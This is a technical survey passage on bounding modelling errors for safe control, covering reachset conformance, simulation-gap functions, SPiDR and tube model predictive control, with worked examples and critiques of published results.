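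The engineer chooses the directions of the generators. The program then looks for the centres and for a scaling factor $\alpha_i \ge 0$ for each generator, so that the reachable sets are as small as possible but contain all the measurements. It measures the size of a set by the side lengths of the smallest box around it, which are linear in the scaling factors. The containment condition is linear too, because scaling the generators shifts the faces of a zonotope without turning them. Let $\Delta y$ be the difference between a measurement and the error-free prediction, and let $c_k$ and $g_{k,i}$ be the centre and the unscaled generators of the reachable set at step $k$. The measurement lies in the set if, for every outward normal $n$ of a face,

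$$n\cdot\Delta y \;\le\; n\cdot c_k + \sum_i \alpha_i\,|n\cdot g_{k,i}|.$$

The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves to the global optimum. If the matrices are also unknown, an outer nonlinear search generates candidate values for them, and the linear program finds the best error sets for each candidate.

### Why one-step tests are not enough

Suppose the state of a cart is its position and velocity, but the controller measures only the position, every 0.1 seconds. The track slopes, which gives the cart a steady acceleration of 0.2 m/s² that the model leaves out. The designer re-estimates the velocity before each step, predicts the next position and records the error, which is always $0.2 \times 0.1^2/2 = 0.001$ metres. An error set that allows ±0.001 metres of error in position and no error in velocity therefore passes every one-step test.

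After ten steps without a new estimate, the reachable positions extend 0.01 metres either side of the prediction, but the real cart is 0.1 metres off. The model already fails at the second step, where the limit is 0.002 metres and the cart is off by 0.004 metres. The slope also adds 0.02 m/s to the velocity at every step. One-step position tests don't detect this because each starts from a new velocity estimate.

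A zonotope with the single generator $(0.001,\ 0.02)$ describes the error correctly. The reachable positions then extend exactly 0.1 metres after ten steps. If the designer allows errors only in the position, fitting to ten-step tests gives ±0.01 metres per step. That set passes every test of up to ten steps but fails at the eleventh, where it allows an error of 0.11 metres and the cart is off by 0.121 metres.

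Measurement error causes a similar problem. In a one-step test, an offset of 0.001 metres could equally belong to $V$ or $W$. Only errors in $W$ accumulate over multiple steps, so longer tests can distinguish the two.

None of this happens if the sensors measure the model's whole state exactly, because each recorded step then gives the modelling error itself.

### A robot arm and its controller

Liu and colleagues apply the method to a Schunk LWA-4P, a six-joint arm whose controller runs every 4 milliseconds. The controller computes torques that should cancel the arm's inertia, Coriolis forces and gravity, so that each joint obeys $\ddot q = u$. The cancellation is imperfect, and the error sets have to cover the remainder. They use 33 minutes and 20 seconds of motion towards random targets and start a new test at every sampling instant, which gives 497,880 tests per joint.

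Each test needs a starting velocity, which the arm doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues estimate it by filtering the recordings after the motion, because this gave smaller error sets than estimating it during the motion. Any error in the estimated starting state ends up in $W$ and $V$, so the sets depend on the estimator as well as the arm.

Liu and colleagues then choose the controller and the error sets together, because many combinations of $W$ and $V$ are compatible with the same recordings, and the one that gives the smallest reachable sets in the recorded tests need not be the best for a controller. The optimisation varies the feedback gains and the scaling factors to minimise the size of the smallest robust invariant set, in which the tracking error eventually stays. All recorded measurements must conform to the model, and the feedback must not exceed the motor limits. Accelerations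 of up to 3 rad/s² are reserved for the planned motion, which leaves 4.27 rad/s² for feedback on the second joint and 17 rad/s² on the others. With the most detailed model, optimising the controller and the error sets together raises the first joint's acceleration error from 0.76 to 1.37 rad/s² and lowers its velocity error from 0.043 to 0.03 rad/s.

The arm then runs the new controller. If the new measurements conform, the procedure ends. Otherwise, Liu and colleagues add them to the data and repeat the optimisation. The table compares the discrete-time versions of their models. Its middle columns describe the first joint before the controller is optimised. The observer is the part of the control software that estimates velocity. The delay is one sampling period in each direction between controller and arm.

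| What the model includes | Size of reachable sets | Acceleration error (rad/s²) | With the optimised controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm | 0.0322 | 2.20 | Arm became unstable |
| Arm, observer | 0.0032 | 1.73 | Arm became unstable |
| Arm, delay | 0.0025 | 1.78 | Two joints needed a second round |
| Arm, observer, delay | 0.0022 | 0.76 | New data conformed at once |

The first model conformed to the initial recordings, but the gains optimised with it made the real arm unstable. For the first joint, the natural frequency (a measure of how stiffly the controller reacts) rose to about 100, from a hand-tuned value of 20. Adding the observer to the model made the reachable sets ten times smaller, nearly as small as with the delay, but the arm still became unstable. A model could therefore fit the recordings closely and still not be good enough for designing a controller. Only the models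 with a delay could predict that high gains would make the reachable sets very large.

Liu and colleagues give two explanations: reachset conformance doesn't transfer stability from a model to the real system, and the initial tests didn't excite the dynamics that mattered. Testing unstable behaviour on purpose could damage the arm or hurt someone, so they recommend trying several models of increasing detail and discarding those that fail.

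With the most detailed model, the final sets range in size from 0.37 to 1.15, where size is the position error in radians plus the velocity error in radians per second. The second joint has the largest set because its motor has the least torque to spare. Optimising the observer along with the controller reduced the size of that set from 1.15 to 0.85. The bounds apply to any planned motion within the reserved acceleration, as long as the errors stay in the fitted sets.

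### Errors that are not additive

An additive error set poorly describes an error that grows with the state, such as the $0.2x$ in the first section's scalar example. The model $x' = (1+\theta)x + u$, with an interval fitted for $\theta$, would be better. Lützow and Althoff extend the method to such errors, which can enter anywhere in a nonlinear model.

One method treats each uncertain quantity as an extra input and linearises the model's output along each test's trajectory. The linearised output depends linearly on the errors, so a linear program can again find the scaling factors. The fit ignores the linearisation error, but the reachable sets computed afterwards include it, so these sets tend to be larger than necessary for strongly nonlinear models.

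They compare this with a version restricted to additive measurement errors on four simulated systems, using 100 data sets for each. When the program was given a description of how the errors entered, its reachable sets were on average as large as those of the true model, while the restricted version's were 1.88 times as large. Even so, the restricted version's sets sometimes failed to contain new measurements of the Lorenz system, in which the uncertain parameters multiply the state.

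The method can also start from data alone. The model is then a formula that predicts the next output from earlier outputs and inputs, so there is no hidden state to estimate. Genetic programming finds the formula by repeatedly mutating and recombining a population of candidates and keeping the best. Choosing candidates by prediction error alone proved unreliable. A formula that predicts the data well may still divide by a quantity that comes close to zero for inputs missing from the data. Its reachable set then becomes extremely large when computed for a whole range of inputs. Lützow and Althoff therefore use the last 5 of 100 generations to select for small conformant reachable sets. This cut the failure rate from 30% to 0.1%, but in the successful cases the sets were still 6.5 times as large as those of the true model. A neural network could replace the formula.

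The method also works for systems that switch between modes. *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Rausch and Althoff, 2022) adapts such a model to measurements of a real autonomous vehicle so that the model can be used to verify collision avoidance.

### Error sets for a cart pole, a reactor and a quadrotor

In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) use fitted error sets to decide whether a control problem justifies using reinforcement learning. They fit an additive set $W$, draw random errors from it in simulation, and compare a predictive controller that ignores the errors with one that is given them all in advance. If this information barely improves performance, a learned controller is unlikely to help either. All three systems are simulated, so the results don't show how well the sets fit real hardware.

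The quadrotor flies 2 to 7 centimetres above the ground, where air deflected by the floor gives it extra lift that the model leaves out. In the error set fitted to 30 trajectories, this ground effect adds between 0.0034 and 0.036 m/s of upward velocity per 0.05-second step, and the errors in the other five coordinates are zero or negligible. On a real drone, the extra lift would also raise the height by up to about a millimetre within the same step. The fitted height error is about a billionth of a metre, so the simulation probably adds the extra velocity at the end of each step, as it does with the unmodelled force in the cart-pole task.

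The fitted interval covers a narrower range of heights than the task. According to the formula in the simulation, a drone hovering at 2 centimetres gains about 0.04 m/s per step, which is more than the upper limit of 0.036. That limit corresponds to about 2.15 centimetres, so the recordings probably include no step that began lower. The interval also excludes zero, and at 20 centimetres, where the ground effect has almost vanished, the true error lies outside the interval even though the model is more accurate there.

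For the chemical reactor, the fitted set is much larger than the errors require. The model uses wrong reaction rates, which always push the temperature error in the same direction. The reported centre of the set implies that no one-step temperature error exceeds about 0.0011 kelvin, so an interval with a half-width of 0.0006 kelvin would contain them all. The fitted half-width is 0.61 kelvin, about a thousand times larger. Schulte and colleagues note that the set also has to account for several steps at once and may not be the smallest possible. But the data include the whole state without noise, so the small interval would have been enough for longer tests too. The excess matters little for their purpose, because even with errors this large, knowing them in advance reduced the controller's cost by only 0.3%. It would matter for a safety proof, which would have to allow for every error in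 the fitted set.

An additive set can discard useful information about the errors, as it does for the cart pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart. In one version, the model leaves out a force produced by friction and an uneven track, and the fitted errors appear mainly in the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity. Knowing these errors in advance cut the control cost by 98%. A statistical test of how strongly the errors depend on the state and action gave 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning could use this dependence and beat the predictive controller in all five training runs, with an average control cost of 96.3 against 104.2. When Schulte and colleagues replaced the force with random noise on all four coordinates, the test gave 0, and reinforcement learning did worse than the predictive controller in all five runs.

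Fitting the sets takes most of the time in this procedure. For a chain of masses and springs, it took about two minutes with 2 outputs and more than two hours with 10. Part of this time can come from the number of zonotope faces, which grows exponentially with the dimension. Lützow and Althoff also offer constraints that use the generators directly. In one of their tests, these handled 100 outputs in 8.5 seconds, while the version based on faces took more than ten minutes with 9.

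### Passed tests and new tests

A single measurement outside a model's reachable set proves that the model is not conformant, but passing tests cannot prove conformance, because the next test may fail. A fitted error set therefore supports a safety claim only for behaviour like that in the recordings, unlike a bound that a solver has proved from known equations. For the arm model with a delay but no observer, new data refuted the error sets of the fifth and sixth joints after one round, and their acceleration errors had to grow by 29% and 40%.

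Lützow and Althoff fitted error sets for EDGAR, an automated research vehicle, to 84 tests of 6 steps each and checked them on 304 new tests of 10 steps. With known vehicle parameters, 98.9% of the new measurements lay in the resulting reachable sets. When they also fitted the parameters, the figure fell to 93.6%, perhaps because the extra freedom let the model fit the 84 tests too closely.

Even 98.9% is less reassuring for a whole test. About 33 of the 3,040 measurements fell outside, and if each came from a different test, 11% of the tests contained a violation. Lützow and Althoff suggest enlarging the fitted sets by a safety factor. A factor of 1.2 raised the two figures to 99.2% and 97.6%, and a factor of 3 covered every measurement. They attribute the large factor to outliers and suggest removing these from the data. That is reasonable for sensor glitches but unsafe if the vehicle really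 moved that way. The factor of 3 also needs checking on further tests, because the validation data were already used to find that it was large enough.

Lützow and Althoff make no mathematical claim about unseen data. They plan to derive probabilistic guarantees, possibly with the scenario approach, which treats the tests as independent random draws. If a linear program fits $d$ numbers to $N$ such tests, then by a standard result a new test of the same kind violates the fitted constraints with an average probability of at most $d/(N+1)$. The vehicle model with known parameters has 16 scaling factors and 84 tests, so the bound is about 19%. The arm's 497,880 tests per joint would give a tiny bound, but tests that start 4 milliseconds apart share nearly all their data, so they are far from independent. The bound also holds only if new tests come from the same conditions as the old ones. Those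 conditions change when the gears wear or when the optimisation changes the controller, as it did for the arm.

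## Simulator and reality: an error bound that depends on state and action

Engineers train many controllers by adding random noise to the simulator, without defining an error set. They hope that a controller that works despite the noise will also work on the real robot. This was already common in the 1990s in evolutionary robotics, where a program breeds controllers by mutating and recombining the ones that perform best.

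### Random noise in the simulator

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved small neural networks to control a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They fitted their simulator to measurements of the robot's sensors and motors, and ran the evolution with no noise, with noise of the measured size, and with twice that much. They loaded the networks onto the real robot and gave its behaviour a score out of ten for how closely it matched the simulation. Each figure below is an average over five runs.

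| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

When controllers were evolved with the wrong amount of noise, some came to depend on that amount. One controller evolved without noise went round the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly that angle, and it hit objects on the side where the controller was blind. A controller evolved with double noise needed the noise to push both light sensors over a threshold at once, and on the real robot it mostly jittered from side to side.

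The scores are subjective, and each figure comes from only five runs. Jakobi and colleagues say they found only inconclusive support for the broader idea that extra noise can cover up a simulator's other flaws. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, turned this idea into two conditions. The controller must rely only on features that the simulator shares with reality, and it must tolerate inaccuracies in how the simulator models them. Controllers evolved in this way worked on two real robots, one of which had to tell a triangle from a square. Jakobi hypothesizes that such controllers will always transfer to reality, but does not prove it.

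Random noise makes a controller more robust but can't give a guarantee, because training almost never produces the worst sequence of errors. Suppose a position follows $x' = x + u + w$ with actions fixed in advance, and the simulator draws $w$ at random between $-0.01$ and $0.01$, independently at each step. Over 100 steps the errors mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.06. A real robot with a steady error of 0.01, which is within the training range, is off by 1 after the same 100 steps. An error set of $\pm 0.01$ includes this run, but the simulator would almost never generate it.

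Real errors are often correlated in this way. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of sensors err together, although in the standard noise model these errors are independent. Adding correlated noise to the simulator improved transfer to the real robot.

### A bound in place of random noise

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, use a simulator to compute an error bound. They work with two descriptions of the same robot. One is a simple mathematical model $g$, which is convenient for designing a controller. The other is a high-fidelity simulator $h$, such as Gazebo or PyBullet, which the designer can run but can't write down as a formula. A *simulation-gap function* $\gamma$ bounds the difference between them in each state coordinate $i$:

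$$|h_i(x,u) - g_i(x,u)| \le \gamma_i(x,u) \quad \text{for every } x \in X,\ u \in U.$$

The error set is now a box $W(x,u)$ whose half-widths $\gamma_i(x,u)$ can vary with the state and action. The containment argument from the first section still applies at each step.

The benefit over a constant bound can be large. Suppose the state has two coordinates between $-1$ and 1, and under the policy each coordinate follows $x_i' = 0.5x_i + w_i$. The errors $w_i$ are at most 0.02, except in the corner where both coordinates exceed 0.8, which makes up 1% of the square. In that corner they can reach 0.3.

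A constant bound has to be 0.3 everywhere, so the smallest invariant box has a half-width of $0.3/(1-0.5) = 0.6$. With the state-dependent bound, the half-width is 0.04, because the system doesn't return to the corner. Even a run that starts at the corner's tip leaves the corner after one step, when its coordinates are at most 0.8. They are at most 0.42 after two steps and 0.23 after three. With the constant bound, the limits for the same three steps are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. If there is an obstacle at $x_1 = 0.5$, a designer using the constant bound can never rule out a collision, because the bound still allows for large errors that occur only in the corner the system has already left.

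### Estimating the gap function

Sangeerth and colleagues assume a finite list of $M$ actions. They choose $N$ sample states so that every state in $X$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of a sample, and run the model and the simulator for one step from each of the $N \times M$ pairs. The designer also chooses some basis functions $p_i(x,u)$, such as $x_1$, $x_1^2$ and $u$. The gap function is a weighted sum of them, $q_i^\top p_i(x,u)$, and a program finds the weights by minimising a number $\eta_i$ subject to

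$$|h_i(x_r,u) - g_i(x_r,u)| \;\le\; q_i^\top p_i(x_r,u) \;\le\; \eta_i \quad \text{at every sample } (x_r,u).$$

To cover the states between the samples, they add a Lipschitz correction, as Knuth and colleagues do:

$$\gamma_i(x,u) = q_i^\top p_i(x,u) + (L_1 + L_2)\,\epsilon.$$

$L_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the absolute error, and $L_2$ is the Lipschitz constant of the fitted function. For a simulated pendulum, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.011 to 0.0056 lowered the largest bound on the angular-speed error from 0.20 to 0.066.

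Sangeerth and colleagues claim "100% correctness guarantees" for this bound. The guarantees hold only if the Lipschitz constants, which they estimate from samples, are not too low.

The optimisation minimises only the peak of the gap function, which undoes much of the benefit of a state-dependent bound. In the example with the bad corner, the constant function 0.3 has the same peak as a function that equals 0.3 in the corner and 0.02 elsewhere, so the optimisation does not favour the second function, even though it is better. Minimising the average over the samples would fix this. In the experiment with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the resulting bound is almost constant. The bound on the error along the $x$ axis is $0.0632 + 0.0038u_1 - 0.0028u_2$, where both actions lie between $-1$ and 1.

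The correction makes things worse because it adds the same amount to the bound everywhere. If the error in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.3 over a strip 0.1 wide, both Lipschitz constants are about 2.8. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound far from the corner increases from 0.02 to 0.076.

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces the basis functions with a neural network, since a poor choice of basis functions can make the bound too large. But a flexible function can change quickly between samples, and the correction has to allow for that. For a simulated Mecanum robot, which can drive sideways, the sampled errors along one axis are at most 0.11 metres. The network's Lipschitz constant of 10 alone adds 0.17 metres to the correction, which totals about 0.20. A constant function needs no such allowance, and the same data support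 a constant bound of about 0.135 metres, so the neural bound is larger even where the network's output is zero.

### Designing a controller against the gap

The controller must work for every next state in $g(x,u) + W(x,u)$. Sangeerth and colleagues use SCOTS, a program that divides the state space into small cells and finds, for each cell and action, all the cells the system might enter. It then works backwards from the goal, much as Bertsekas and Rhodes did with target sets.

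In both of their 2024 experiments, a controller designed without the gap function failed in the simulator and one designed with it succeeded. The pendulum had to keep its angle between 0 and 0.2 radians and its speed within 0.5 radians per second. The set of starting states from which the controller promises this became smaller once the design included the gap. The TurtleBot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. (The printed formula for the pendulum's speed error turns negative near an angle of $-0.2$, which is impossible for a bound on an absolute value, so it must contain a mistake. The controller's task doesn't include those angles.)

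### When the simulator is random

Gazebo can also simulate sensor noise and imperfect motors, in which case the same state and action lead to different next states. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran their earlier TurtleBot controller 1,000 times from the same start in such a simulator, and the robot collided 44 times.

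Their new gap function bounds the error of the average next state:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\, h_i(x,u,\xi) - g_i(x,u)\,\big| \le \gamma_i(x,u),$$

where $\xi$ stands for the simulator's randomness. Nobody knows this average exactly, so they run the simulator $K$ times from every sampled pair and use the mean of the results. If $V$ bounds the variance of the next state, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that this mean is off by more than $\delta$ to $V/(\delta^2 K)$. The program adds $\delta$ to the sampled error before it fits the function. A second margin covers the randomness between samples, with a failure probability of at most $2V/(\delta^2 K)$. Adding up both probabilities over the three state coordinates gives the TurtleBot's gap function a confidence of 95.95%, with $K = 1{,}000$.

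The controller designed with this function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same start, a clear improvement on 44, although a true collision rate of up to about 0.3% is still compatible with this result. For the pendulum, the reported confidence is 93.8%. The average of 1,000 trajectories stayed within the limits, while the controller based on the older gap function violated them.

The reported confidence doesn't match the printed margin. The margin for the TurtleBot's position is printed as 0.01, which would give a failure probability of 7% for each position coordinate, not the reported 0.28%. A margin of 0.05 would give 0.28%. More importantly, the fitted function has to be correct at all samples at once, but Chebyshev's inequality covers only one state-action pair at a time. The proof uses the failure probability of the worst single pair and doesn't add up the probabilities over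 the grid. For the 441 possible actions in a single state, 0.28% each adds up to more than 100%. The function may still be correct, because the mean of 1,000 runs is usually much more accurate than Chebyshev's inequality implies. A tighter inequality, such as Bernstein's, could probably repair the proof.

The data requirement is also hard to reconcile with the reported time. Covering the TurtleBot's three-dimensional state space with $\epsilon = 0.017$ takes at least 4.9 million samples. With 441 actions and 1,000 repeats, this comes to about two trillion simulator steps, or 70 million a second over the reported 8.7 hours on one desktop computer. On a flat floor the robot moves the same way wherever it is, so sampling only its heading would be enough, at about 80 million steps. Sangeerth and colleagues may have done something like this, but they don't describe it.

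A correct bound on the average doesn't guarantee that individual runs are safe. If half of the runs pass 0.3 metres to the left of a narrow safe corridor and the other half 0.3 metres to the right, the average path runs down the middle and every run crashes. The bound also concerns a single step from a known state. In a nonlinear system, feeding each average back into the model doesn't generally give the average path over many steps. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the expected trajectory, and leave the true trajectory to future work.

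The bounds are also very large relative to the robot's speed. The TurtleBot drives at up to 1 metre per second, so it covers at most 0.01 metres in a 0.01-second step. The gap function allows a position error of about 0.063 metres per step in the 2024 version and 0.112 in the 2026 version. Errors of that size could cancel every movement and hold the robot at its starting point, so no controller could guarantee that it reaches the target. Neither paper gives the details of the controller design, but it can't have allowed for errors this large at every step. The experiments therefore show that the new controllers do better in the simulator, but they don't confirm that the printed bounds are the reason.

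### The gap between simulator and robot

All of these bounds compare a mathematical model with a simulator. If $f$ is the real robot, the triangle inequality gives

$$|f_i - g_i| \;\le\; |f_i - h_i| + |h_i - g_i| \;\le\; \rho_i + \gamma_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ bounds the difference between the robot and the simulator. The gap function supplies only $\gamma_i$. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator closely matches reality, which amounts to setting $\rho_i$ to zero, and they test their controllers only in simulators. If the simulator leaves out wheel slip, no amount of simulator data will reveal it.

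Finding $\rho_i$ requires measurements of the robot itself, as in reachset conformance. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* estimates such a gap as a single number with a probabilistic guarantee. A designer could add this number to $\gamma_i$ to get a bound for the physical robot, as long as both hold for the same time step and region.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

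*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between simulator and robot without measuring it. It builds on *domain randomization*, a common training method closely related to adding noise. The method trains a policy in many copies of the simulator, each with different values for physical properties such as friction, mass or motor strength. The policy must keep its expected total cost, averaged over the copies, below a budget.

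Domain randomization can fail even when every simulator is close to reality. In an example from As and colleagues, one action earns more reward but is more likely to lead to a state with a permanent cost. With one choice of numbers, the probability of reaching that state is 55% in all the simulators and 60% in reality, and the budget allows 55%. Domain randomization picks this action and goes over budget on the real system. A more cautious action would have met the budget, with a real probability of exactly 55%.

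The extra cost in reality has a bound. Let $C$ be the expected sum of all future costs, where a cost $t$ steps ahead counts with weight $\alpha^t$ for some discount factor $\alpha < 1$. Then

$$C_{\text{real}} \le C_{\text{sim}} + \frac{\alpha L}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\,[D(x,u)].$$

$D(x,u)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. For deterministic systems, this is the size of the modelling error. $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost as a function of the state, and the average is over the states and actions that occur in simulation. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and $L = 1$, an average error of 0.01 per step can add 0.99 to the cost.

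Since $D$ is unknown, SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement among $n$ simulators with different parameters. At every training step, it runs all $n$ from the same state and action and computes the variance $v(x,u)$ of their predictions, summed over the state coordinates. It then replaces the cost $c$ with $c + \lambda v$ and trains the policy with an ordinary safe-reinforcement-learning algorithm. In tests on three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to satisfy the constraint.

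The penalty depends on state and action, like a gap function. For a pole balanced on a cart, the disagreement is largest near the upright position, where a small push has a large effect. As and colleagues compared this penalty with lowering the cost budget in simulation, which is equivalent to a uniform penalty. On their real race car, even a training budget of zero did not keep the cost within the limit, partly because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met that budget. They also note that a uniform penalty makes the policy too cautious in states where the simulator is accurate.

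### What SPiDR guarantees

The safety theorem requires the penalty to be at least as large as the true term with $D$. As and colleagues prove that a suitable $\lambda$ makes the penalty large enough with high probability, under several assumptions. The expected future cost must be Lipschitz in the state, and the state space must be bounded. The simulators' predictions must differ by some minimum amount everywhere, since otherwise the variance could be zero where the error is not. The real system and each simulator must also be close to the average of the simulators in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

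The assumption about divergence is the most doubtful, because the divergence is infinite if the real system can reach a next state that no simulator predicts. It is also infinite between a deterministic simulator and a continuous mixture of such simulators, so one would have to add noise or round the states to a finite grid. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions may match and all be wrong.

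SPiDR did better in experiments than this suggests. In six simulated tasks, the test systems differed from the training simulators in ways that training had not included, such as a different pole length or realistic tyre forces on a race car. SPiDR kept within the cost limit on all six tasks, while plain domain randomization exceeded it on all six. The training simulators' disagreement over other parameters must have been large enough in the states that mattered, although no theorem ensures this.

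SPiDR's guarantee limits expected cost. If each crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, a budget of 0.1 allows a crash in one run out of ten, or more if the crashes come late and are therefore discounted. A proof that uses an error set rules out crashes during the steps it covers. Because its guarantee is weaker, SPiDR is practical for systems far too complex for cell-by-cell controller design.

One of these is the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow commands for speed and direction and incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer part of its range. The other hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with a higher cost for faster collisions. As and colleagues trained policies from five random seeds and tested them in ten trials on the Go1 and five on the car. SPiDR kept the average cost within the budget on both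 robots. Domain randomization met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both robots. On the car, SPiDR's more cautious policy also earned more reward, because the faster policy from domain randomization often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward compared with simulation.

The designer cannot compute the right $\lambda$ from the theorem, because it depends on the unknown distance between the simulator and reality. To set it, As and colleagues choose a range of values for which the penalty is about as large as the cost. They start with the highest value on the real robot and lower it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial $\lambda$ is high enough, which the designer has to judge from experience with the simulator.

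## Predictive controllers that correct the error as they go

SPiDR accounts for the modelling error during training, and the policy then runs on the robot unchanged. *Model predictive control* (MPC) deals with the error during operation. At every step, the controller measures the state, uses the model to find the best sequence of actions for the next $N$ steps, and applies only the first action.

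Replanning alone corrects a lot of error, but it doesn't make the system safe. A plan that is safe in the model can be unsafe in reality, and the controller can steer the system into a state from which no safe plan exists.

### Recursive feasibility

A controller can run out of safe plans even if its model is perfect. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and plans one second ahead. It needs 40 metres to stop, but covers only 17.5 metres in one second of full braking. The controller therefore keeps finding plans that avoid the wall until the car is 17.5 metres away, which is too late to stop.

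An MPC is *recursively feasible* if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at every later step (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*). Designers usually ensure this by requiring every plan to end in a *terminal set*, in which a simple known controller can safely keep the system forever. For the car, this could be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall.

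With a perfect model, we can build a plan for the new state by dropping the action just applied from the current plan and adding one action of the terminal controller at the end. This plan is safe and also ends in the terminal set. So if the first planning problem has a solution, all later ones do too. Since every solution respects the constraints, the system is safe for all time, although each plan covers only $N$ steps.

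Li and colleagues compute suitable sets for models that are ReLU networks. They divide the state space into boxes and repeatedly remove those from which they cannot confirm that the system can return to the remaining boxes. They treat the network as the true system, so $W$ contains only zero. If the model has an error, the argument fails at its first step, because the system doesn't reach the state predicted in the old plan.

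### Tube control step by step

Tube control repairs the argument for a bounded error. Mayne, Raković and Seron (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, give the standard version, for linear systems. Let the real system follow $x' = Ax + Bu + w$ with $w \in W$. The controller plans with the error-free model, $z' = Az + Bv$, and applies the planned action plus a correction:

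$$u = v + K(x - z).$$

Subtracting the two equations shows how the deviation $d = x - z$ develops:

$$d' = (A + BK)\,d + w.$$

The planned action $v$ does not appear in this equation, so the deviation behaves the same way whatever the plan is, and the designer can bound it once, before the system runs. Let $S$ be a robust invariant set for the equation. If the deviation starts in $S$, the real state is always in $z + S$, and these sets form the tube.

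The next step is *constraint tightening*. If the real state must stay in a set $X$, the planned state must stay in the smaller set of points $z$ for which all of $z + S$ lies in $X$. The correction also uses some of the action range, so the planned actions must leave room for every possible value of $Kd$. The controller solves the planning problem with these tighter limits, applies the first action with its correction, and plans again.

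At each replanning step, Mayne and colleagues let the optimiser choose the model's starting state $z_0$ along with the actions, as long as the measured state lies in $z_0 + S$. This restores recursive feasibility because, after one step, the real state lies in $z_1 + S$, where $z_1$ is the state the old plan predicted. The optimiser can therefore start from $z_1$, and the rest of the old plan, extended by one terminal action, is still valid.

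The scalar example from the first section had the true system $x' = 1.2x + u$, the model $x' = x + u$, and an error of at most 0.2 while $|x| \le 1$. Let $|x| \le 1$ and $|u| \le 1$ be the constraints, and let $K = -0.5$. The deviation follows $d' = 0.5d + w$, so $S$ is the interval $|d| \le 0.4$. The planned state must therefore satisfy $|z| \le 0.6$. The correction can reach $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so the planned input must satisfy $|v| \le 0.8$.

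If the system starts at the limit, $x = 1$, the plan can only start at $z = 0.6$. If the plan is to move to 0 in one step, $v = -0.6$ and the correction is $-0.2$. The real system moves to $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, at the edge of the tube around 0. The optimiser can then choose $z = 0$ and a plan with no input, which has zero cost, and the feedback alone brings the state to zero. The tightened constraints also keep the state within $|x| \le 1$, where the error bound of 0.2 is correct. In general, a designer can keep the state where the error bound is valid by including that region among the constraints.

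Without the feedback term, the controller would have to tighten the constraints more with every step of the plan. For a plan that starts from the measured state, the table shows how far from zero the planned state may be, first with actions fixed in advance and then with feedback.

| Steps ahead | Limit on the plan, no feedback | Limit on the plan, $K = -0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
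| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 10 | no plan possible | 0.60 |

The guarantee in this example requires reserving 40% of the state range and 20% of the action range. A better gain reduces the amount reserved. With $K = -1$, the correction cancels the whole deviation in one step, as in the method of Knuth and colleagues, and the tube shrinks to $|d| \le 0.2$ while the action reserve stays at 0.2. With $K = -1.5$, the controller overshoots, so the tube returns to $|d| \le 0.4$ and the action reserve rises to 0.6.

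Tube control adds little computation during operation. Rakovic and Mayne (2005) describe a version whose planning problem is a standard quadratic program, only slightly harder to solve than the one for a system without disturbances. Nonlinear models are more difficult because the deviation depends on the planned state, and a single set $S$ computed in advance may be very large or not exist.

### ADAPT: tracking a simulated run

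*ADAPT* applies tube control to a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The policy has to work on the first attempt on a target system with somewhat different dynamics. The method runs the policy in the simulator from the real starting state and records the trajectory. On the target system, an MPC then tracks this trajectory by choosing the actions that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from the recorded states and actions.

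The target system differs from the simulator by some $w \in W$. The simulator is a black box, so the MPC plans with an approximate model of it, and that model's error lies in another compact convex set $D$. The total error is therefore in $W + D$.

Let $C(x,t)$ be the lowest tracking cost that the MPC can achieve from state $x$ at time $t$. According to the tube theorem, every trajectory of the target system stays in the sets

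$$\{x : C(x,t) \le d\}$$

for some constant $d$. The proof takes a 2011 theorem by Mayne and others on tube control of nonlinear systems and replaces its disturbance set with $W + D$. A second result limits the loss of reward compared with the simulator to $c\,T\sqrt{\|W+D\|}$, where $T$ is the length of the run, $\|W+D\|$ is the size of the largest total error, and $c$ is a constant. Because of the square root, the designer has to cut the error to a quarter to halve this bound. The reward must also change gradually with the state and action. If a robot earns reward only inside a small target, following the recorded path closely may earn nothing.

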